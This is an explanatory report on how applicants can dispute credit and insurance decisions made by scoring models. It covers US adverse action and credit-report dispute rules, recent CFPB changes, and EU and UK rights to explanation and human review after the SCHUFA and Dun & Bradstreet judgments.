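A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. Regulation B, as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lets the lender either list its specific reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender must give its main reasons, and can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low.

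When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS reports in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The lender must state that this company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose the credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Applicants then have 60 days to request a free copy of the report.

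These rights depend on where the lender got its data. In an example from PYMNTS, an applicant can dispute a rental history with the reporting agency that sold it to the lender. If a landlord sent the history directly to the lender, the applicant can ask what kind of information it was but has no agency file to correct.

A lender's refusal notice might give the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a stock phrase from Regulation B's sample forms. The notice wouldn't have to include the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, because under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

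### Disputing the file

Aisha would start by telling the reporting agency that the car loan is wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the agency must investigate free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time. Within five business days, it must send the dispute and the relevant information she supplied to the company that reported the debt, known as the furnisher. The furnisher must check its own records and report back to the agency.

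The agency can drop a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, for example because the consumer hasn't given enough information to investigate. Otherwise it must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify. The verification rule helps consumers, because people who contest a score usually have to prove that it is wrong. If the car lender has lost its records or never replies, the agency must remove the loan even if Aisha has no receipt. It can put the loan back only if the lender certifies that the entry is accurate, and it must then tell her.

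The agency must send the consumer written results and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation, according to the U.S. Code (2017). Consumers can also ask how the agency checked the item. If the agency keeps the item, they can add a statement of dispute to the file. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the consumer write it. Later reports must include the statement or a summary. This could help if a loan officer reads the file, but probably not if a model uses only account data.

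Correcting the file does not reverse the refusal. If the consumer asks, the agency must notify lenders that received the report in the past six months, but the Act does not require the lenders to reconsider. Aisha would have to ask for a new decision or apply again, and by then the seller may have found another buyer. Fannie Mae's procedure for credit report errors could be faster, but only the lender can start it.

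A consumer whose dispute fails can sue the agency if it didn't investigate reasonably. They can also sue the furnisher, but only if they first sent the dispute through an agency. If the violation was careless, they can recover their actual losses. If it was willful, they can instead claim between $100 and $1,000, and the court may add punitive damages. They have to sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of when it occurred.

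The Supreme Court limited these lawsuits in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent businesses reports on only 1,853 of them during the period at issue, and the Court held that only those people could sue over the false flag. Someone who finds an error before any lender sees it can still dispute it, but will have trouble winning damages for it in federal court.

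### How lenders choose the reasons

The simplest credit model is a scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each input and adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender looks for the inputs on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the lender can use the average for all applicants or for those whose total points were at or slightly above the minimum needed to pass. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

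These two comparisons can produce different main reasons for the same refusal. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and refuses an applicant who has 180:

| Input | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 78 | 82 |
| Debts | 60 | 66 | 98 |
| Age of accounts | 70 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 240 |

Regulation B lets a lender identify the main reason for refusing an applicant by comparing the applicant with either people who just passed or all applicants. In this example, the applicant's payment history score is 28 points below that of people who just passed, and the debts score is 6 points below, so the main reason is payment history. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 32 and 38 points, so the main reason is debts.

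Now suppose the payment history is accurate, but the debts include a loan the applicant has paid off. Removing it would add 25 points and bring the total to 205, enough for approval. A lender that compares the applicant with everyone would point them towards the mistake, while one that uses the other comparison would point them towards late payments. An applicant who remembers paying late might then not look any further.

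More complex models don't simply add up points, so the lender has to estimate how much each input mattered. It can change one input at a time to a typical value and see how far the score rises. Or it can use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose a model takes off 30 points for a short credit history and 40 points for having both late payments and high debts, but nothing for either of those alone. If an applicant has all three problems, fixing either the late payments or the debts would restore 40 points, so the first method ranks both above the short history. Shapley values divide the 40 points equally between late payments and debts, 20 each, so the short history becomes the main reason.

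The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the key factors behind a credit score to be listed in order of importance. A score can have more than one such order, because the ranking depends partly on the method used to measure importance. A lender could therefore choose the acceptable method that leads to the fewest objections.

### When the data are right and the weight seems wrong

Neither law gives applicants a procedure for disputing how much weight a model gives to accurate information, such as one late payment. The reporting agency investigates only whether an item in the file is complete and accurate. It can find out whether the payment was late, but not whether a late payment should lower the score by 30 points.

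Regulation B entitles applicants to know why a lender refused them credit, but it doesn't require the lender to respond if they object to the reason. In an example from the official interpretation, a lender that refuses someone because of the age of their car must disclose that reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Applicants can ask the lender to reconsider, and some lenders will, but the regulation leaves that decision to the lender.

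If a lender's scoring system uses an applicant's age to predict repayment, Regulation B requires the system to be statistically sound and the lender to revalidate it periodically. But applicants have no right under Regulation B to see the validation, so they can't check whether the lender met the standard. In the European Union, by contrast, a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA allows some people to contest the scoring itself.

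Even some complaints about data don't fit easily into the dispute procedure. In *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), a driver objected that her credit report listed a large final payment on her leased car, which she had no duty to make. The lower court had rejected her claim because it depended on how the lease was interpreted. A federal appeals court in New York revived the claim, holding that an error can involve a legal question as long as the error is objectively and readily verifiable. The ruling helps people whose contracts are clear, but not those whose liability is in doubt.

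From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). With this wider access, an applicant could check a rental record even if the bank got it directly from a landlord.

### Credit-based insurance scores

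Many insurers also use credit files. A credit-based insurance score uses information such as late payments and debts to estimate how much someone is likely to cost in claims. In a 2007 study of car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that these scores predict claims and that African Americans and Hispanics were overrepresented among people with the lowest scores. Although the scores predict claims overall, a careful driver who pays bills late may have good reason to object to theirs. Some states, including California, don't let car insurers use credit at all.

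The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, so insurance customers have no right to a list of reasons under Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require insurers to send a notice when they increase a charge because of a credit report, but people buying their first policy from an insurer have no earlier price to compare with.

In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about the insurers Safeco and GEICO, the Supreme Court ruled that an insurer owes a new customer a notice only if the price is higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored the customer's credit. The Court rejected the customers' argument that an insurer should notify everyone who would have paid less with a better credit score.

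Suppose an insurer charges $900 to people with excellent credit, $1,400 to people with poor credit, and $1,100 when it ignores credit. It must send a notice to anyone who pays $1,400. But if an error in someone's file makes their excellent credit look middling, they pay $1,100, which is $200 more than they would without the error. The insurer doesn't have to tell them that their credit report affected the price.

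The Court worried that if insurers sent notices to nearly everyone, people would ignore them. The concern is reasonable, but the rule leaves out many people who could save money by checking their files. The Court also held that reckless violations count as willful, which makes larger damages possible. Safeco had wrongly assumed that the notice requirement did not apply to first-time customers, but the Court found this reading of the law reasonable enough not to be reckless.

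Many states give policyholders further rights, based on a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators. When a dispute shows that a credit file was wrong, the insurer must recalculate the premium within 30 days of learning of the error and refund any overpayment for up to the past 12 months. People who are refused credit have no similar right to a new decision.

The model law also lets people ask for an exception if something like a serious illness or a divorce hurt their credit. They can present evidence to overrule the score by explaining why their late payments are a poor guide to their future claims.

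### How often files are wrong and disputes succeed

The best evidence on error rates is old and comes from a study that the FTC completed in 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three big agencies and dispute any errors that might affect their scores. They invited people at random and matched the participants to the national distribution of credit scores, though people who agreed to take part may still have differed from those who didn't.

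About 26% of the participants found at least one potentially important error, and 21% got at least one report changed. The credit scores of 13% changed as a result, and around 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have given them a cheaper car loan. Most of the errors that people found therefore had little effect on the price of credit, but roughly 200 million Americans have credit files, and 5% of them is about 10 million people.

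The outcome of a dispute doesn't prove whether the file was accurate. An agency must delete items that it can't verify, even if they are correct, and errors may remain after a failed dispute. In a follow-up that the FTC published in 2015, 84 of 121 participants whose disputes had not fully resolved the problem still believed that some of the information was wrong.

Newer figures come mostly from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to companies and tracks the responses. The agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, of which 5.8 million were about credit and other consumer reports, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The most common problem was incorrect information. Companies reported non-monetary relief, such as correcting a report, for 40% of the credit and consumer reporting complaints they received. They closed 51% with only an explanation, and about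 one complaint in 5,000 led to a payment.

The 40% covers only people who complained, so it is not an error rate or the success rate of ordinary disputes. Someone with one wrong debt may also file separate complaints against all three agencies and the furnisher. Companies classify their own responses, although the CFPB found that their most common mistake was to record a response that gave relief as one that gave only an explanation.

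The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of errors. The CFPB attributes part of the increase to credit repair firms, social media advice and AI agents, which make it easy to send duplicate or baseless complaints. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one nationwide agency accounted for more than 90% of them. Either that agency receives far more fraudulent complaints than its competitors, or it suspects fraud much more readily.

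Consumers and agencies often disagree about whether a dispute took place. About 90% of people who complained to the CFPB about the big three agencies said they had already tried to fix the problem with the agency. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which mainly covers January 2024 to June 2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed one about as often as consumers reported one. By the end of the period, all three agencies were taking more than 50 days on average to respond.

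This disagreement matters more now that the CFPB has changed its complaint process. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports that people with an error in their credit report must first dispute it with the credit reporting agency and wait 45 days before they complain to the CFPB. The CFPB is also considering letting these agencies return complaints from people who have not used the dispute procedure. If an agency has no record of a dispute that someone did send, that person could lose the option of complaining to the CFPB as well.

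People who want to complain must now also click through three extra pages, which consumer advocates expect to reduce complaints, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). A drop in complaints wouldn't necessarily mean that credit files have become more accurate.

### Federal policy in late 2026

The CFPB once gave lenders explicit guidance about refusals by complex models, announcing in a press release that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The accompanying *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) made no exception for lenders that cannot explain their own models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick a reason on the sample form if it didn't accurately describe the real one. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit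 because of their spending habits would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The same day, it withdrew a circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a dispute, and an advisory opinion on people's right to see their files.

Withdrawing the guidance did not change the law. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific main reasons for refusing credit, and under the official interpretation these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Lenders that can't explain their models are therefore still not exempt. But borrowers can no longer cite a current statement from the federal regulator rejecting this excuse, so some lenders may be more willing to try it.

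In 2026, the CFPB made models harder to challenge by removing the "effects test", also called disparate impact, from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no adequate business justification, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. This was the closest that credit law came to letting people dispute a model's weights. Black applicants, for example, could argue that an input excluded many of them while doing little to predict default. However, one person with a refusal letter could seldom use the test, because they had no access to other applicants' files.

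The new rule removed the effects test from Regulation B on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists two other changes, to the ban on discouraging applicants and to special-purpose credit programs, but neither affects adverse action notices.

Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organizations filed the other lawsuit on October 29. In the meantime, home buyers may be able to bring disparate-impact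 claims under the separate Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court recognized such claims in 2015.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In *Credit Reporting*, the law firm Goodwin counted four public enforcement actions over credit reporting, monitoring and repair in 2025, and six such matters that the CFPB dropped. Consistent with that record, the firm predicted in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) that the CFPB would bring no new enforcement actions except over the data that furnishers supply.

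Bank regulators still pay attention to models. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. An examiner can press a bank to fix a bad model, but that pressure won't get a refused applicant a new decision.

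## The right to contest automated decisions in Europe

People in the European Union can object to some credit scores as well as to the facts behind them. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement, and Article 15 lets people ask how the software reached them. What a refused borrower can do under these articles depends largely on two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

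### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals, which are the GDPR's introductory notes, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU read it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as a ban that applies even if the person never objects.

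Companies and public bodies can still automate such decisions in three situations, and the source of the safeguards depends on which one applies.

| Why automation is allowed | Where the safeguards come from | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | Article 22 itself | A human steps in, the person can state their view, and the person can contest the decision |
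| EU or national law authorises it | The authorising law | "Suitable measures", which under the CJEU's reading include the same three rights |
| The person has explicitly consented | Article 22 itself | The same three rights |

In addition to those three rights, the CJEU requires a law that authorises automated decisions to make the company use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. These duties concern the quality of the model, which borrowers mostly can't challenge under US credit law. But Article 22 doesn't give someone who is refused any way to test whether the company has met them.

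Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Companies must also provide this information unasked when they collect data from someone or get it from another source. In practice, a refused applicant usually has to ask, because a general privacy notice can't explain an individual result.

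### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to banks, shops and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

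OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a credit score is itself an automated decision.

SCHUFA argued that only the lender makes a decision. That position would have left borrowers with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

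The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it significantly affected the applicant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. So an agency makes an automated decision when it scores someone and another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to give that person a contract.

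The judgment doesn't define how strong the reliance has to be. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is below its cutoff, whatever else their files contain. That bank clearly draws strongly on the score. Another bank feeds the same score into its own model along with 20 other inputs, and refuses 60 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The score may still have decided some of those refusals, but its general influence is weaker. The same SCHUFA score could therefore be an automated decision when it goes to the first bank but not the second. Applicants can't easily find out which kind of bank they dealt with, because the refusal rates are in the bank's records.

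If the score is a decision, the ban applies and the agency needs one of the three exceptions. In OQ's case, the only possible basis for an exception was section 31 of Germany's data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 was sufficient, because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically breach the ban.

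Section 31 is more specific than the GDPR about what may go into a score. The data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and a score can't be based on addresses alone. An unpaid debt may count only in certain cases, for example if a court has confirmed it or the debtor has acknowledged it. It may also count if the debtor has not disputed it and the creditor has sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned that a credit agency might hear of the debt. A person who disputes a doubtful bill at once can keep it out of their score on that last ground, which is much easier than contesting a refusal afterwards.

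SCHUFA had also argued that courts should check only whether an authority had handled a complaint properly. The judges disagreed. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains that a person whose complaint fails can now have a court re-examine its substance.

### What explanation a company owes

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court to protect its trade secrets and lost in October 2019.

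The agency then gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, concluded that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court found clear signs that the agency's account was untrue. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

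The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the agency gave her on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to see the scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This would have let her check whether the agency had treated her like everyone else.

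The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced their result. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. A company can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex.

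The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote pointed out that such an explanation can be true and still not reveal a mistake in the file.

CK can also ask for the data themselves under a separate part of Article 15, which gives people the right to see and check their data. This right covers scores that the agency generates as well as facts that it collects. The CJEU said that CK could use it to get the assessment that the phone company had relied on. If this differs from the score that the agency first showed her, the agency must explain the difference. A refused applicant should therefore ask for both the data and the explanation. Together they provide the inputs on file, which Freiesleben and colleagues count among the strongest grounds for reversing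 a decision.

The ruling also requires that the explanation enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A phrase such as "excessive obligations in relation to income", which can be enough in a US refusal notice, would probably fail this test unless the lender also said which obligations it had counted.

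### Who decides what is a trade secret

Before this ruling, an agency could refuse to explain a score by saying its method was secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ. Now the agency must hand the supposedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which would include the list of scores that the expert wanted CK to have.

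An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR prohibits such general exemptions, because a country can't settle in advance what must be decided case by case.

The procedure protects both sides reasonably well if the authority has staff who can understand a scoring model. If it doesn't, the applicant may have less protection than it seems, because they can't point out mistakes in documents they never see. In CK's case, the City of Vienna accepted the agency's word that it had complied, even though the agency had provided no further information since losing in court.

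Both cases were also slow. OQ waited more than five years between her complaint and the CJEU's judgment. CK won her first court case in 2019 and still had no proper explanation in February 2025, when the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Vienna. Few people would spend that long arguing about a cheap phone contract, so these rights depend heavily on companies complying without a lawsuit.

### What a refused applicant can demand

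Suppose Aisha, the hypothetical home buyer, lives in Germany and applies for a personal loan of €15,000 on a bank's website. The website rejects her application within seconds because a credit agency gave her a low score. The agency's file still lists the car loan she has paid off.

An applicant whom a bank has turned down should start with the bank. She can ask whether a person took part in the decision, which agency supplied the score and what data the bank holds about her. If the bank's own software made the decision, the bank must also explain the software's logic. The GDPR gives companies one month to respond to such requests, and up to two more months if a request is complex.

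Next, Aisha can ask the agency for its data on her, the exact score it sent to the bank, and an explanation. She should name the bank and the date, because CK was shown a different score from the one that counted against her. The agency must give Aisha her data and score in any case, but it must give her the explanation only if the bank drew strongly on the score.

Once Aisha finds the car loan, she can have the entry corrected, whether or not the decision was automated. While the agency checks the entry, she can ask it to stop using the data. After correcting the entry, the agency must normally inform the companies that received the wrong data. The GDPR also requires companies to show that they comply with its principles, including accuracy, so Aisha can argue that the agency must show that the debt exists. However, the GDPR has no rule as clear as the American one that an agency must delete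 what it can't verify.

It makes sense for the applicant to contest the refusal only after her file has been corrected, because a reviewer who looks at the old file will probably refuse her again. She can then ask the bank for a human review using the corrected file and give any other facts in her favour, such as years of rent paid on time. If the agency's score counts as a decision, she can also contest it with the agency, but only the bank can give her the loan.

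If the bank or agency doesn't cooperate, Aisha can complain to the data protection authority for free, go to court, or do both. The authority can obtain any information it needs from the company, and she can appeal to a court if it rejects her complaint. She can also claim compensation, but the CJEU held in a separate 2023 case that a breach of the GDPR alone doesn't entitle someone to it. She would have to show that the breach harmed her, for example because she had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere.

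A US borrower can find out the reasons for a refusal more easily, but Aisha can demand that a person reconsider it.

### What the law leaves undefined

Article 22 doesn't require a person to give evidence when contesting a decision. An objection is enough to start a review, so in Huang and Grote's terms there is almost no triggering standard. Article 22 also has no overturn standard, so a reviewer could either check only that the software read the file correctly or judge the applicant afresh.

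European data protection authorities favoured the more thorough review in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant. This would let an applicant present overruling evidence. But the guidelines are not binding law, and they don't specify how strong the new evidence has to be. A right to human review also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch mistakes.

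The one-month limit also covers requests under Article 22, but the GDPR requires the company only to report within that time what action it has taken. A bank could argue that it has met the deadline by replying that a review has begun. Article 22 sets no deadline for the result and doesn't require the bank to keep its interest rate available in the meantime. It also sets no time limit for applicants to contest a decision.

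The law is also unclear about what should happen when a score, rather than an input, is wrong. People can have inaccurate data corrected, but a single borrower can rarely prove that a probability is inaccurate, because the evidence is in the agency's records. Aisha has a better chance if she can show that the agency didn't follow its own method. CK made this kind of complaint, relying on a contradiction between two results from the same agency.

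Article 22 of the GDPR requires that people have a way to contest an automated decision, but it leaves the outcome to the company, the authority or a court. It doesn't require a lender to reverse its decision, even if an applicant proves that the score was wrong.

Companies may also try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, but under the 2018 guidelines, token involvement doesn't count. If a loan officer spends 20 seconds on each of the software's 500 recommended refusals and confirms them all, the decisions are probably still solely automated. They probably aren't if the officer studies the files and approves 40 of those applicants. The CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case makes this tactic less useful to credit agencies, because their scoring is still automated, and if a loan officer nearly always follows the score, that is good evidence that the bank draws strongly on it.

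No clear line separates price differences that affect a person significantly from those that don't. Refusing a mortgage affects the applicant significantly, but charging an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest may not. In the CK judgment, the court didn't discuss whether losing a phone contract worth 10 euros a month was significant enough, so the judgment offers little guidance on small differences.

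### How agencies, regulators and courts have responded

SCHUFA first responded to the 2023 ruling by arguing that it affected few decisions. The company said most of its clients considered its score important but didn't usually base a decision on it alone. This may be true of many banks, but a score can be decisive in practice even if a bank also looks at other things.

In 2026, SCHUFA introduced a simpler score to replace its secret scoring method. The new score adds up points for 12 criteria, and people can see how many points they received for each. This makes it easier for them to find mistakes in their files and see what earns points, but they still have no procedure for arguing that a criterion deserves fewer points.

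The German government tried to repair the legal basis for scoring. In February 2024 it proposed replacing section 31 with rules that would have banned the use of addresses, social media data and bank account transactions in scores. Parliament didn't pass the bill before the early election of February 2025.

German courts have since had to decide what it means for a lender to draw strongly on a score. People who sued SCHUFA without showing how a particular lender used their score have struggled to meet this test. Under the CJEU's ruling, the agency's liability depends on the lender's practice, which only the lender can document.

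Data protection authorities have had more success with lenders that fail to explain their decisions. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit, and the company didn't give them an adequate explanation when they asked. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure to explain in 2023, before the SCHUFA ruling. Such failures are much easier to prove than flaws in a model. The fines may encourage other lenders to answer requests, but they don't reverse the rejections.

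### Newer rights to an explanation or review

Borrowers gained a more specific right on 20 November 2026, when the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) began to apply. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, that person can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to state their view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. If the lender refuses the application, it must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

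The directive avoids some of the disputes over Article 22. It applies even if automated processing is only part of the assessment, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a loan officer. Borrowers also don't have to prove how strongly the lender relied on a score. But the directive doesn't say when a reviewer must change the result. It generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages, so it would help Aisha with her personal loan but not with buying a home, and it wouldn't have helped CK with an ordinary phone tariff. Each country applies the directive through its own law, so the details can vary. The right is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

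The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems if the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that set prices for life and health insurance, but not systems that price home insurance. A homeowner whose premium depends on a flood model therefore can't use Article 86, even if the insurer uses AI.

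Under Article 86, the organisation that uses the system must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies even if a person made the final decision. It doesn't include a review of the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The rules for high-risk systems on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the new timetable in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval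 in June. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a borrower could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that the right depends on the high-risk classification, and that this part of the Act doesn't apply yet. Until a court settles the point, a refused borrower is better off relying on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban in its version of Article 22 with a general permission. These provisions have been in force since February 2026. A company can now automate significant decisions without relying on a contract, a law or consent, unless it uses sensitive data. It must give people information about each decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without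 meaningful human involvement, and the government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

British courts may consider the CJEU's recent judgments but don't have to follow them, so it is uncertain whether a British credit agency counts as making a decision when a lender draws strongly on its score.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Explanation, human intervention, contest |
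| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Explanation, human review of the assessment and decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk AI | Explanation only |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, contest |

### The dispute over relaxing Article 22

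The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would keep the same three exceptions and the right to contest, but make the exception for contracts easier to use.

At present, a company that relies on this exception must show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. On a strict reading, automation is hardly ever necessary for a loan, because a bank employee could assess the application instead. The Commission wants to make clear that a company can automate the decision even if a human could make it.

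Business groups welcome this because it would give them more legal certainty. The law firm Noerr wants the EU to go further, and in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* it calls for genuine reform of data law so that the rules don't stifle AI innovation at an early stage.

Lenders have a serious argument about cost. Suppose a bank receives a million applications a year and refuses 200,000. If an employee spent ten minutes on every application, the bank would need about 100 full-time reviewers. If the bank automated every decision and 5% of the refused applicants asked for a review, one reviewer could handle the requests at the same pace. Under a looser rule, banks that now add a token loan officer to stay outside Article 22 might also admit that their decisions are automated. Their customers would then clearly have the right to contest those decisions.

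The drawback in the same example is that no person would review the cases of the other 190,000 refused applicants, some of whom would have won if they had complained. People who don't know their rights, or don't speak the language well, are probably less likely to complain. The change would save money largely because most people don't contest decisions.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition into a permission and make automation the default in areas such as credit. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also wants to keep the general ban. The civil liberties group Liberties points to the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud after using software to select suspicious cases.

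The Dutch scandal is a good warning about automated risk scores but a weaker argument against this change, because welfare decisions normally depend on the exception for decisions authorized by law, not the one for contracts. Officials also handled many of the cases the software selected, so having a human in the process wasn't enough to protect the parents. EDRi's objection applies more directly to lending, because a bank would use the contract exception.

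Governments have been cautious about the proposal. An early Council draft seemed to drop the change to Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. Part of the change returned in the April draft, which kept the ban and its limited exceptions but moved the looser test of necessity into a recital, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also included a recital stating that a company may automate a decision that a human could make. Such a recital would still help lenders because courts use recitals to interpret the law, though it can't override the article itself.

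A joint draft report from two Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Final negotiations can't start until Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) puts that in February, so the current Article 22 will remain in force at least into 2027.

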